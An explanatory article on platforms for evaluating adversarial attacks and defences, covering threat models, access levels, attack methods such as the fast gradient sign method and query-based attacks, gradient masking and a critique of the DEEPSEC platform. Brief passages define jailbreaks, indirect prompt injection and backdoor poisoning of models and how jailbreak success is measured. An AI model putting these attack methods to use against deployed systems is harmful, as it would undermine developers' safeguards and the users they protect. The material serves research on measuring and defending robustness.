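# Platforms for comparing adversarial attacks and defences at different levels of attacker access

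## Attacks, defences and what an attacker can reach

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. An attacker may alter a photograph so that an image classifier mislabels it, plant bad examples in the data a developer trains on, or word a request so that a chatbot gives an answer its developer meant to block. How well an attack works depends on what the attacker can reach. Someone who holds a copy of the model can calculate which changes will do the most damage, while someone who can only send it queries has to find them by trial and error. A *threat model* describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits. The *access level* is the part that sets out what the attacker can see, query or change.

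In 2004 researchers showed that altered emails could get past the simple linear classifiers in spam filters, and around 2013 two groups independently found a general method for fooling neural networks. Thousands of papers have followed. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), their results are "routinely incomparable" because the field lacks reliable benchmarks and papers use different assumptions and methods. One response is the evaluation platform, which runs many attacks against many defences under stated access levels and scores every run by the same rule.

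### The main kinds of attack

Take a classifier f and an image x whose correct label is y. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, which is a small change to each pixel value. The result, x + δ, is an *adversarial example* if δ is no larger than a limit ε and the model gets x + δ wrong. The attack can take either of two forms:

- untargeted: f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
- targeted: f(x + δ) = t, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where t is a wrong label that the attacker picked in advance

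The limit ε is the *perturbation budget*. Its meaning depends on the pixel scale and on how the evaluator measures the size of δ. Many experiments use the largest change to any single pixel value, written ‖δ‖∞. With this measure and a pixel scale from 0 to 1, ε = 0.05 lets the attacker lighten or darken every pixel by up to a twentieth of the full range. Other experiments use the Euclidean length of δ or the number of pixels changed.

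Text has no obvious ε, because words are discrete and a chatbot's user can usually type anything. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets around a developer's restrictions on a model's output, for example by getting the model to answer a request it would normally refuse. *Prompt injection* exploits the way applications combine trusted instructions with untrusted text. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will later read, and the victim is often the person using the model. In *poisoning*, the attacker changes the training data or the training process so that the finished model misbehaves. One kind of poisoning plants a backdoor, a pattern that triggers the bad behaviour whenever it appears in an input.

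### One image under four kinds of access

The field's best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a pattern too faint for a person to notice, which changed the classifier GoogLeNet's output. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture with the labels "panda" before the change and "gibbon" after. The change to each pixel was limited to ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

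That was a *white-box* attack: the attackers had the model's parameters and could compute its gradients. During training, a number called the loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has one entry for each pixel value. Each entry shows whether raising that value would make the answer worse or better, and how steeply. Goodfellow and colleagues kept only the signs of those entries and moved every pixel value by ε in the damaging direction:

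x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss and θ the model's parameters. To aim for "gibbon", the attacker computes the loss for that label and subtracts the signed gradient instead of adding it. Either way, the attack needs a single backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that this "fast gradient sign method" is designed for speed, not to find the smallest change that would work. Taking several smaller steps gives better results.

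Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such a faint pattern matters. The model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. Shifting each one by 0.007 in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by 0.007 × 150,528, or about 1,054 times the average size of a weight. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, and if all the weights were equally large, they would typically change the total by less than three times the size of one weight. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks are linear enough to have the same problem. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that models rely on features that do not match human perception.

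An attacker who cannot see inside the model has *black-box* access, and the attacks available depend on what the model returns. If it returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by sending in many slightly noisy copies of the panda image and noting which ones raise the score for "gibbon". This is called a *score-based attack*, and it requires many queries.

An attacker who sees only labels gets much less information, because the model labels nearly every noisy copy of the panda "panda". A *hard-label attack* can instead start with a picture that the model already labels "gibbon" and move it towards the panda while checking that the label stays the same. The attack can use the share of noisy copies of the current picture that keep the label "gibbon" as a substitute for the missing score.

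Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured how many more queries an attack needs when the attacker sees less of a classifier's output. They attacked one ImageNet classifier with ε = 0.05 and a random target label for each image. With the full set of class probabilities, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images, at a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label and its score, it succeeded on 93.6%, at 49,624 queries. With only the top label, it succeeded on 90% of a smaller sample of 100 images, at about 2.7 million queries. An evaluation that reported only success rates would make these attackers look nearly equal, although the number of queries rises more than 200-fold. At $2.40 per 1,000 queries, a price they quote for one commercial image service, the median attack would cost about $28 with full scores and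 about $6,500 with labels alone.

The fourth attacker cannot query the target while making the image. The attacker trains or downloads another classifier, a *surrogate model*, uses the white-box attack on that model to alter the panda image, and sends the result to the target. Such a *transfer attack* works to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on two networks that read handwritten digits, one ordinary and one hardened by special training. Examples made on the hardened network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time, and examples made on the ordinary network fooled the hardened one 19.6% of the time. Attacking the hardened network directly, with its own gradients, gave a lower error rate, 17.9%. An attacker with full access can do anything an attacker with less access can, so a white-box result below a transfer result suggests that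 the white-box attack was not the strongest available.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Every comparison uses two metrics. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under attack. *Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attempted examples or goals on which the attack succeeds.

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an untargeted attack then fools it on 540 of those 900. The classifier still labels 360 of the 1,000 correctly, so its robust accuracy is 36%. If the evaluator attacked only the 900 correctly labelled images, the attack success rate (ASR) is 540/900, or 60%. An evaluator who attacks all 1,000 and counts the 100 existing errors as successes will report 64%. If a targeted attack also causes 540 errors but produces the intended label, "gibbon", on only 200 of the 900 images, the targeted ASR is 22%,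 while robust accuracy is still 36%. All these figures depend on the attack used, and a stronger attack on the same model would give a lower robust accuracy.

For language models, the usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that end in a harmful answer. Some models answer some of these requests without any attack, so *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and evaluation of prompt attacks and defences, also records that baseline. If a model answers 10 of 100 harmful requests when a user asks plainly and 40 when an attack rewrites them, the ASR is 40%, but the attack has added a net 30 percentage points. The number of new harmful answers can be higher than 30. If the rewriting garbled 4 of the original 10 requests too badly to get a harmful answer, the attack produced 34 new harmful answers and lost 4 old ones.

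### The main kinds of defence

Some defences change the model through training. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to reduce their digit classifier's error rate on fast-gradient examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. In two control runs, training on random noise of the same size left error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%. The test used the same one-step attack as the training, so the improvement may not extend to better attacks. Vassilev and colleagues note that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. The counterpart for language models is safety training, which includes further training on examples of refusals.

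Other defences change the model's input instead of the model itself. For images, randomised smoothing adds noise to many copies of the image and returns the most common label. It is provably robust to perturbations up to a certain Euclidean length, but only for some test images. For text, a defence can paraphrase the prompt, or run several randomly altered versions and combine the answers, which multiplies the computation needed for each request.

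Detectors look for signs of an attack in the prompt or image, the model's internal activations, or its answer. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. Output filtering checks the answer before the user sees it and blocks or replaces anything that breaks the rules.

Any of these defences can look effective simply by blocking too much. One input filter that Hong and colleagues tested deletes listed words such as "kill", so a question about how to kill a frozen program would lose its verb. Their output filter, which matches answers against a list of banned phrases, substantially reduced harmful answers but also did large damage to ordinary ones. A platform therefore has to report a score for harmless requests alongside the ASR.

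### What a platform contains

Hong and colleagues built a platform named PromptSecurity, which describes each experiment as a combination of model, attack, defence, dataset and judge. With the record of the run, that gives the six parts that any evaluation platform needs:

- a target model, with its version and settings
- an attack, with its budget and any helper model it uses
- a defence, or none, which together with the model makes up the system that the attacker faces
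- a dataset of images or harmful requests, with fixed identifiers so that every method meets the same items
- a scoring rule, which decides what counts as success
- a log

PromptSecurity logs the prompts and answers, the scoring decisions, all settings, the number of queries, the running time and the date. The date matters because a company can change a hosted model without notice. Hong and colleagues treat two results as directly comparable only when the components and their relevant settings match.

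An attack on an image classifier can be scored by comparing two labels, but an attack on a language model needs a *judge*, usually another model, to decide whether the answer is harmful. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a small check of four automatic judges against human labels. The best judge agreed with people on 82.0% of answers from undefended models and 90.0% of answers from defended ones. The judge that was weakest on undefended models agreed with people on 69.4% of those answers and 78.7% of answers from defended models. Because the judges' accuracy changes when a defence is in place, some of a defence's apparent effect may be judging error.

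A library of attacks supplies only one or two of these parts. In CleverHans, an early library, the user calls a function for the fast gradient sign method, sets ε and gets back an adversarial example, as *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes. The user still chooses which images to attack, which ε to allow and how to count success, so two teams can run identical attack code and publish figures that can't be compared. A platform fixes and records those choices, and is often built on a library. DARPA (2021), the US defence research agency, describes its test bed Armory as a platform for repeatable evaluations of defences. Armory uses tools from a separate Python library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. According to Armory's *Scenarios*, the software reads a configuration file, runs the evaluation for a given threat model and saves the metrics.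 NIST's platform, Dioptra, lets researchers swap datasets, models, attacks and defences. NIST's *Dioptra Test Platform* explains that it makes results reproducible by automatically taking snapshots of an experiment's resources.

### The NIST vocabulary

The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, is the current official vocabulary for threat models, though its use is voluntary. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and has separate lists for predictive models, such as classifiers, and generative models, such as chatbots.

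| | Predictive models | Generative models |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Availability breakdown, integrity violation, privacy compromise | The same, plus misuse enablement |
| Capabilities | Control of training data, model, test inputs or source code; query access; limits on control of labels | Control of training data, model or outside resources; query access |
| Knowledge | White-box, grey-box, black-box | White-box, grey-box, black-box |

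An availability attack stops other people from using the system. An integrity attack makes the system give the answers the attacker wants, and a privacy attack extracts training data or details of the model. Misuse enablement is the goal of most jailbreaks. "Outside resources" are the web pages and documents that a model reads while it works, and an attacker who controls them can carry out indirect prompt injection. The limit on labels applies to a poisoner who can add training examples but cannot choose how the developer labels them. All four panda attackers want an integrity violation and control the test input, but they differ in what they know and whether they can query the target.

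Capability and knowledge are separate entries because an attacker may be able to read a model's parameters without being able to change them. The terms for knowledge are the least settled part of the scheme. In NIST's general definition, given by Vassilev and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data, and an attacker who has the parameters but not the training data is grey-box. Their description of white-box attacks on classifiers, however, requires only knowledge of the architecture and parameters. In PromptSecurity, Hong and colleagues similarly define white-box access as access to parameters, architecture and gradients, and grey-box access as access to limited signals such as the probabilities of output words. Someone who downloads an open language model whose developer keeps the training data secret is therefore a grey-box attacker under NIST's general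 definition and a white-box attacker in PromptSecurity.

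## How access levels are defined and why they must match

The terms "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" do not fully specify an attacker's access. NIST and PromptSecurity use them differently, and so do research papers. In *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, a grey-box attacker knows the target's architecture but not its parameters, or has similar training data. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025), on defences against backdoors, counts anything between white-box and black-box as grey-box. In *Keep It Real* (2025), the three terms describe what the attacker knows about the defence. Its black-box attacker can use the classifier's gradients but does not know that a defence is present. Most other papers would call that attacker white-box, so two "black-box" results can come from attackers with very different access.

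### Four axes and a half-empty table

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, describe an attacker by four separate facts instead of one word. They collected 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, published from 2014 to 2023, and sorted them by:

- whether the attacker can query the target before sending the final image
- what the target returns: only a label, confidence scores for the k likeliest labels (top-k), or scores for every label
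- how far the attacker's own data overlaps with the target's training data: not at all, partly or completely
- whether the attacker has enough of that data to train a useful model

A malware author trying to evade a victim's scanner may be unable to query it. A customer who runs an encrypted model on their own hardware, by contrast, can query it without limit but can't read its parameters. Overlap between datasets refers to their underlying distributions, so two collections of dog photographs can overlap completely without sharing a picture.

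Many attackers have no data of their own and download a ready-made classifier as a surrogate. Suya and colleagues record these attackers as having no data, but judge the overlap by the data used to train the surrogate. Most published transfer attacks therefore fall in the row for complete overlap and little data.

The four axes give 24 combinations:

| Attacker's data | No queries | Label only | Top-k scores | All scores |
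|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, little or no data | Studied | Studied | One attack | Studied |
| No overlap, enough data | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Partial overlap, little data | Studied | Empty | Empty | Studied |
| Partial overlap, enough data | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Complete overlap, little data | Studied | Studied | Empty | Studied |
| Complete overlap, enough data | Studied | Studied | Empty | Studied |

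Half the cells in the table are empty, which means that Suya and colleagues found no attack designed for those combinations. A defence's robustness in those settings is unknown, and an attacker there can still use any method that needs less access. Eight of the twelve empty cells are in the two rows where the attacker has plenty of data that doesn't fully match the target's. Suya and colleagues think this may be the most relevant case in practice, since anyone can collect images from the internet but few people can sample from a company's private training data. The top-k column contains a single attack, by Ilyas and colleagues, although many commercial services return this kind of answer.

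*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has since studied an attacker in this gap. The attacker can query the target and also has a reference model and a dataset, neither of which matches the target's training distribution. The attacker computes gradients on the reference model and trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input, to find the few directions in which those gradients mostly point. The attacker then runs an ordinary query attack, trying random changes only along those directions.

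We can expect so few directions because, for small changes, a classifier with C labels behaves like C linear functions of the image, so each gradient combines at most C patterns. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels and 150,528 pixel values, that is less than 1% of the possible directions. The patterns can differ from image to image, though, and the derivation doesn't guarantee that two models share them. Experiments suggest that they partly do, since the restricted search improved both score-based and hard-label attacks, even when the reference model and data differed substantially from the target's.

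The four axes don't cover every assumption about the attacker. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) uses a smaller grid of model access against type of auxiliary data, and notes that much of the black-box literature also assumes the attacker knows the target's architecture. The table above has no row or column for that knowledge.

### Why access is not a ladder

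Many pairs of these attackers cannot be ranked from weaker to stronger, because one attacker has at least as much access as another only if that is true on every axis. Let a and b list two attackers' access, with one entry per axis. Then a ≤ b if no entry of a exceeds the matching entry of b. This ranking is called a *partial order* because it leaves some pairs unranked.

Suppose one attacker has a million images from the target's training distribution and no queries, while another has 10,000 label-only queries and no data. The first can train a good surrogate but never learns whether an image fooled the target. With queries, the second can check each image, but has to search without a surrogate's gradients. Which attacker does better depends on the target and could differ between two defences. The same is true when one attacker has 1,000 queries that return every score and another has 100,000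 that return only a label.

Perturbation budgets can also be impossible to rank. A limit on the largest change to any pixel allows a faint change across the whole image, while a limit on the number of changed pixels allows a drastic change to a few. In their guide to testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call it meaningless to compare a defence built for one limit with a defence built for the other.

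Some access levels can be ranked. At a fixed number of queries, top-k scores are at least as useful to an attacker as a label, and a full set of scores is at least as useful as the top k. White-box access ranks above all of these because an attacker with the parameters can run the model privately and compute any label or score. If the target is a finished classifier, the training data add nothing to this in principle, since the parameters already determine the output for every input. Control over training is a separate matter. According to NIST, a backdoor attacker usually needs to control both the training data and the test inputs. That attacker ranks above one who can only poison the data and one who can only alter test images, but those two can't be ranked against each other.

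### Why more access should never lower success

The comparison that cast doubt on a white-box attack against a digit classifier works for any two attackers who can be ranked. Let S\*(a) be the success rate of the best possible attack with access a, where a now includes the query budget and ε. If a ≤ b, the attacker with b can run every attack open to the attacker with a and ignore the extra access. It follows that

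S\*(a) ≤ S\*(b).

More information, more queries or a larger ε can't hurt the best attacker. An evaluator never measures S\*, however. The evaluator runs a particular attack and records its success rate S(a), which can be no higher than S\*(a). Measured success can therefore fall as access rises, and the fall is informative. Suppose a hard-label attack succeeds on 40% of images and a white-box attack on the same model, with the same images and ε, succeeds on 25%. Then

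25% = S(white-box) < S(hard-label) = 40% ≤ S\*(hard-label) ≤ S\*(white-box),

and the white-box attack has missed at least 15 percentage points of what was possible.

The argument also depends on accurate scoring. If a language model's judge labels harmless answers as harmful, the measured rate can rise above S\* and would then no longer be a lower bound.

A fall usually has one of two causes. The white-box attack may be badly set up, with too few steps or the wrong step size, or the defence may cause *gradient masking*, which makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the underlying weakness. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few values, a tiny change to the image usually leaves the rounded version unchanged, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction. A hard-label attack doesn't need the model's gradient, so it can still work much as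 it did before.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) list five warning signs of gradient masking in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Two of them violate the inequality above: black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones, and a larger ε does not increase attack success. They examined nine defences from one 2018 conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly.

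Carlini and colleagues add a check that needs no second attack. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and the attacker can change each one by up to ε = 0.5, the attacker can turn any image into the same solid grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If a defence seems to keep more accuracy than that, something is wrong with the attack.

These checks can expose a bad evaluation, but passing them is only weak evidence that the evaluation is sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five warning signs. They trained an image classifier on 100 ImageNet classes with adversarial training at ε = 4/255, and then trained others with the noise added. Under a ten-step gradient attack, one noisy version kept 60.6% accuracy and the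 plain one 50.9%. When the attacker averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy version fell to 44.5%. This attack required no more access than the first, but it turned an apparent gain of about 10 points over the plain version into a loss of about 6.

*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes four more defences whose robustness earlier tests had overestimated. The five signs did not reveal these overestimates. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) proposes one remedy, which is to take six measurements while a gradient attack runs to detect when the search has gone wrong.

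### A worked example with two defences

In an invented example, defence A keeps 70% accuracy against a hard-label attacker, and defence B keeps 50% against a white-box attacker, on the same images and with the same ε. Because the attackers had different access, A's 20-point lead does not show which defence is stronger.

The only firm facts are upper limits. A's true robust accuracy against the best hard-label attacker is at most 70%, and B's against the best white-box attacker is at most 50%. Perhaps A would keep 60% against a white-box attacker, and B only 55% against a hard-label one. Then A is better against both. Or perhaps A's gradients lead straight to its weaknesses, so that it would keep 20% against a white-box attacker, while B would keep 80% against a hard-label one. Then B is better against both. To find out, the evaluator has to run the two missing tests. Suppose they come out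 the second way:

| Invented results | Hard-label attacker, 10,000 queries | White-box attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 70% | 20% |
| Defence B | 80% | 50% |

B now ranks first against both attackers, by 10 points against one and 30 against the other. With 1,000 test images, the margin of error on the smaller gap is about 4 points. If B had kept only 60% against the hard-label attacker, the table would still be useful, but the better defence would depend on which attacker the user expected to face.

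Attackers with matching access can use different attack code on each defence, since an attack tuned for A may be hopeless against B. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a varied set of attacks, adapted to each defence, and counting an image as lost if any of them succeeds. Suppose that A's accuracy had been 75% under the white-box attack and 70% under the hard-label attack. Out of 1,000 images that A had classified correctly before the attacks, the white-box attack fooled it on 250 and the hard-label attack on 300, including 200 on which both succeeded. A white-box attacker can use both attacks, so 350 images are lost and A's white-box result should be recorded as 65%.

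Testing only white-box attackers is right for a defence that claims to withstand everyone, since white-box robustness implies black-box robustness and not the reverse, as Carlini and colleagues say. But the implication holds for true robustness, which nobody has measured, and a masked gradient can make the white-box figure too high. White-box tests can also miss the value of a defence meant for a narrower job. If a company keeps its spam filter's parameters secret and wants query attacks to need many queries, every option it is considering may have white-box accuracy close to zero, and the options would differ in the number of queries an attacker needs.

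In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make the case for matching when comparing attacks on language models. They argue that attack success rates are estimates, and that a comparison is sound if the quantities being estimated are comparable and each measurement is a valid estimate of its quantity. In their medical analogy, no one would call a new treatment better because its two-year survival rate was higher than the old treatment's three-year rate, however many patients took part. For a jailbreak, the quantity depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the test draws on, and the conditions of the attack, including whether it was built on the target or on another model.

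The number of tries an attacker gets matters as well. An attack that works one time in ten will succeed on about 65% of requests if it gets ten independent tries at each, because 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. A paper that reports the best of ten tries can make this attack look better than one that works 40% of the time on a single try.

### What happened when attackers had equal access

Suya and colleagues ran experiments to see how much mismatched comparisons had distorted the literature on image classifiers. They began with the little-studied top-k setting. The attacker wanted a particular wrong label, could make up to 100,000 queries, and saw only the top label and its score. The existing attack by Ilyas and colleagues starts from an image of the target class, as a hard-label attack does, so that the visible score is always the one for that class. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack, a strong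 random-search method designed for full scores, to work in the same way. The adapted attack did much better than the existing one as the number of queries grew.

Yet SignFlip, a hard-label attack that ignores the score, beat the new attack over most of the range. An attacker who sees the score can also run SignFlip, so seeing it can't make the attacker weaker. Attacks designed for top-k answers are therefore still poor, and a defence tested only with them would look safer than it is. There is much room for improvement, since by their account the best hard-label attack succeeds about 20% of the time at 10,000 queries, while attacks with full scores nearly always succeed.

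A second experiment overturned the published claim that ODS-RGF, an attack that uses surrogate models to choose which changes to try on the target, needs fewer queries than the Square Attack. In the original comparison, the Square Attack had no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave it the same four that ODS-RGF used, in the simplest way they could think of. They made adversarial examples on the surrogates, sent them to the target, and ran the Square Attack only on the images for which those examples failed. They called this combined attack Hybrid-Square.

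| Attack | Uses the surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Yes | 100% | 117 |

Compared with the Square Attack alone, ODS-RGF appears to cut the number of queries nearly in half. Compared with Hybrid-Square, which has the same access, it needs more than ten times as many queries and succeeds slightly less often. Most of its apparent advantage over the Square Attack therefore came from having surrogates. Some of the same researchers had published the idea behind Hybrid-Square before ODS-RGF appeared.

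Transfer attacks have no query count to equalise, so papers often compare them after the same number of steps on the surrogates. Suya and colleagues object that an attacker cares about time and cost, and one attack's step can take far longer than another's. They compared 11 attacks, all extensions of the fast gradient sign method, on 100 ImageNet images and gave each attack 30 minutes per batch of five. MIDI-FGSM was slightly behind SMI-FGSM after the same number of steps, but it was nearly twice as fast and came out ahead when both had the same time. MIDI-FGSM produced the intended label on fewer than 20% of images with the usual 40 steps, and on nearly 80% when given enough steps.

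A change that large is well outside the sampling error for 100 images. Smaller changes, such as another attack's rise from about 75% to 85%, are less certain. Running time also depends on the hardware and on how well the code is written, as Suya and colleagues acknowledge, so a ranking by time compares particular programs on a particular machine.

Running an attack for longer did not always help. Against one adversarially trained target, success peaked at about ten steps, although the attack was still making progress on the surrogates. This doesn't contradict the inequality, since an attacker with more time can still stop after ten steps. But an attacker who can't query the target can only use the surrogates to decide when to stop, and the attacks fooled the surrogates almost immediately, long before success on the target levelled off.

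Attacks that do query the target can rank differently depending on whether they are given the same number of queries or the same running time. Suya and colleagues compared two hard-label attacks, BayesOpt, which does a lot of local computation to choose each query, and RayS, which does very little. BayesOpt succeeded more often when both were limited to the same small number of queries, but RayS succeeded more often when both had the same running time. When the target returned every score, the Square Attack beat a version of BayesOpt under both limits.

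Easy tests can hide such differences. In the full-score experiment, the Square Attack succeeded on about 35% of images with its first query, which is just random noise. When Suya and colleagues switched to an adversarially trained target, the best and worst transfer attacks were as much as 30 points apart. A year later, *RobustBlack* (2024) found that researchers still tested new black-box attacks with large ε, small networks and undefended targets, and that simple adversarial training stopped most of the leading attacks.

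### Differences within a level

Comparing results level by level may still be unfair, because attackers within one level will differ however finely a platform divides its levels. In Suya and colleagues' table, an attacker with 100 queries is in the same column as one with 100,000, and "partial overlap" could mean a few shared labels or nearly all of them. Two results from one cell may be no more comparable than two results that share the word "black-box". Dividing attacks into levels might even make things worse, by making a poor comparison look fair.

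The objection is right about levels used as labels, and the best reply is to treat a level as shorthand and report the value on every axis beside it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the query budget, computing resources and time allowed separately from the attacker's knowledge, since each affects the result. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) puts black-box attackers who can see logits, the raw scores from which a language model chooses its next word, in a separate category. An image platform could replace "black-box" with "label only, 10,000 queries, ε = 8/255, no data, knows the defence, one hour on one graphics card". Readers could then check whether another result has the same values and, if not, whether the two attackers can be ranked.

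Full reporting does not require testing every combination of settings, which would soon take too much compute. The 24 cells, with five query budgets and three values of ε, make 360 settings for each defence, some of them redundant. The ordered axes can often be covered with few runs. If the evaluator logs the query at which the attack first succeeds on each image, a single run of 100,000 queries will usually give the success rate at every smaller budget. Carlini and colleagues describe a similar saving for ε. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change needs to run only once per image, and sorting the images by the size of that change gives the whole curve of accuracy against ε.

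Access levels hardly need to vary in whether the attacker knows how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues argue that an evaluator should always assume the attacker does, even when the attacker can't see the model's parameters. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, a standard rule in cryptography, where the design is public and only a replaceable key is secret. *Keep It Real* defines black-box access as the attacker being unaware of the defence, a case that Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying.

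The attacker's data is the hardest axis of access to quantify. An evaluator can count images, but there is no agreed measure of how closely one dataset resembles another, and Suya and colleagues found few experiments that vary even the amount of data. Until there are more such experiments, it is most practical to give every attack in a comparison the same named dataset and the same surrogate models.

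## Experiments that cross attacks with defences on image classifiers

The simplest way to test every defence against the same attacks is to build a grid with a row for each attack and a column for each defence. Ten attacks and ten defences make 100 cells. The evaluator runs every attack against every defence on the same images with the same ε, and records the remaining accuracy in each cell.

A cell in the grid is informative only if its attack had a real chance of working. The evaluator has to run the attack on the defended model itself, with the access specified for that row, correct code and enough steps to finish the search. The defence should also have been designed to withstand the ε used. Even then, the evaluator runs the same attacks on every defence, whether or not those attacks suit it.

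Most readers want a single number for each defence, and there are three obvious ways to get one from a column. They always come out in the same order:

per-image worst case ≤ accuracy under the strongest single attack ≤ average accuracy over all attacks

The per-image worst case counts an image as a failure if any attack in the grid fools the model on it. None of the three measures can be lower than the true robust accuracy, so the per-image worst case, which is the lowest of them, is the closest estimate. Adding a weak attack to the grid can never raise the per-image worst case, but it can easily raise the average.

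### DEEPSEC

In *DEEPSEC*, Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) described their platform as the first uniform system for evaluating and securing deep learning models. They reimplemented 16 attacks and 13 defences with a common interface and tested them on two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They also measured side effects, such as how visible an attack's changes are and how much a defence reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

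Ling and colleagues trained an undefended network on each dataset and picked the images to attack. They ran every attack on the undefended network and saved the adversarial examples. They then produced a defended version of the network with each defence and tested the saved examples on all the defended versions. Running each attack once instead of 13 times saved a great deal of computing. They concluded that all the defences were "more or less" effective, and that a simple form of adversarial training did better than the stronger form most researchers preferred.

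*A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (Carlini, 2019) argued that almost none of this was sound. Its most serious objection is that the defences were tested with saved examples made against the undefended model, which is called *oblivious evaluation*. Ling and colleagues described their tests as "non-adaptive and white-box", but they never computed gradients on a defended network. In effect they ran transfer attacks, with the undefended network as the surrogate. In Carlini's analogy, a cryptographer can't judge the cipher RC2 by replaying the exact mathematical pattern that breaks a different cipher, DES.

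Much of the attack code was also faulty. Carlini checked four attacks and found that DEEPSEC's versions were much weaker than they should have been:

| Attack | Success rate in DEEPSEC | Success rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, ε = 0.3 | 30.4% | 66%, with Carlini's code on the same network |
| JSMA, which changes a few chosen pixels | 76% | 95%, with the official code in CleverHans |
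| Basic iterative method (BIM), ε = 0.3 | 75.6% | 100%, in earlier research |
| Projected gradient descent (PGD), ε = 0.3 | 82.4% | 100%, in earlier research |

BIM repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and keeps the image within ε of the original. PGD does the same from a random starting point. The figures for these two attacks come from different networks, so they are weaker evidence than those in the first row, where only the code differed.

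Carlini checked only one defence, adversarial training with PGD examples, and found three faults in it. Ling and colleagues trained on clean images as well as adversarial ones, used a small network where the method needs a large one, and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. These faults may explain why the simpler form of adversarial training performed better. Carlini pointed out that correct public code already existed for all five methods and that Ling and colleagues had not compared their own code with it.

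Such errors also occur in tests of a single defence. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, reduced a published defence's robust accuracy to 0% by correcting one line of its evaluation code.

DEEPSEC's results had no error bars. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version of the fast gradient sign method 16 times, and its success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If two attacks both vary that much, the difference between single runs has a standard deviation of about 9.6 points, so a gap of less than about 19 points could easily be chance. Many of the gaps between attacks in DEEPSEC were smaller than that. Carlini's own code had a success rate of 66%, almost five standard deviations above the average for DEEPSEC's version, and that difference is far too large to be chance.

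Another mistake made a weak attack look stronger than a strong one. LLC is a one-step attack that targets the label with the lowest predicted probability, and ILLC is its stronger, multi-step version. Against PGD adversarial training, DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 39% for LLC and 16.3% for ILLC. But it had tested only the examples that fooled the undefended network, which were 134 out of 1,000 for LLC and all 1,000 for ILLC. LLC therefore fooled the defended network about 52 times and ILLC 163 times.

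Some of the tests also allowed changes too large to be meaningful. Ling and colleagues used ε = 0.1 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, about three and six times the usual limit, and up to 0.6 in other tests. With ε = 0.6, an attacker can move any pixel to any value between 0.4 and 0.6, which is enough to replace the picture with a low-contrast copy of a different one. On MNIST, the attack succeeded less often at ε = 0.6 than at ε = 0.2, a sign that it was not working properly.

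Carlini concluded that readers should use the main results only as evidence of how well attacks transfer from undefended models to defended ones. According to the critique, most of the defences that DEEPSEC called more or less effective had no robustness against the best known attacks. Carlini also presented the critique as a poster at the conference that published DEEPSEC.

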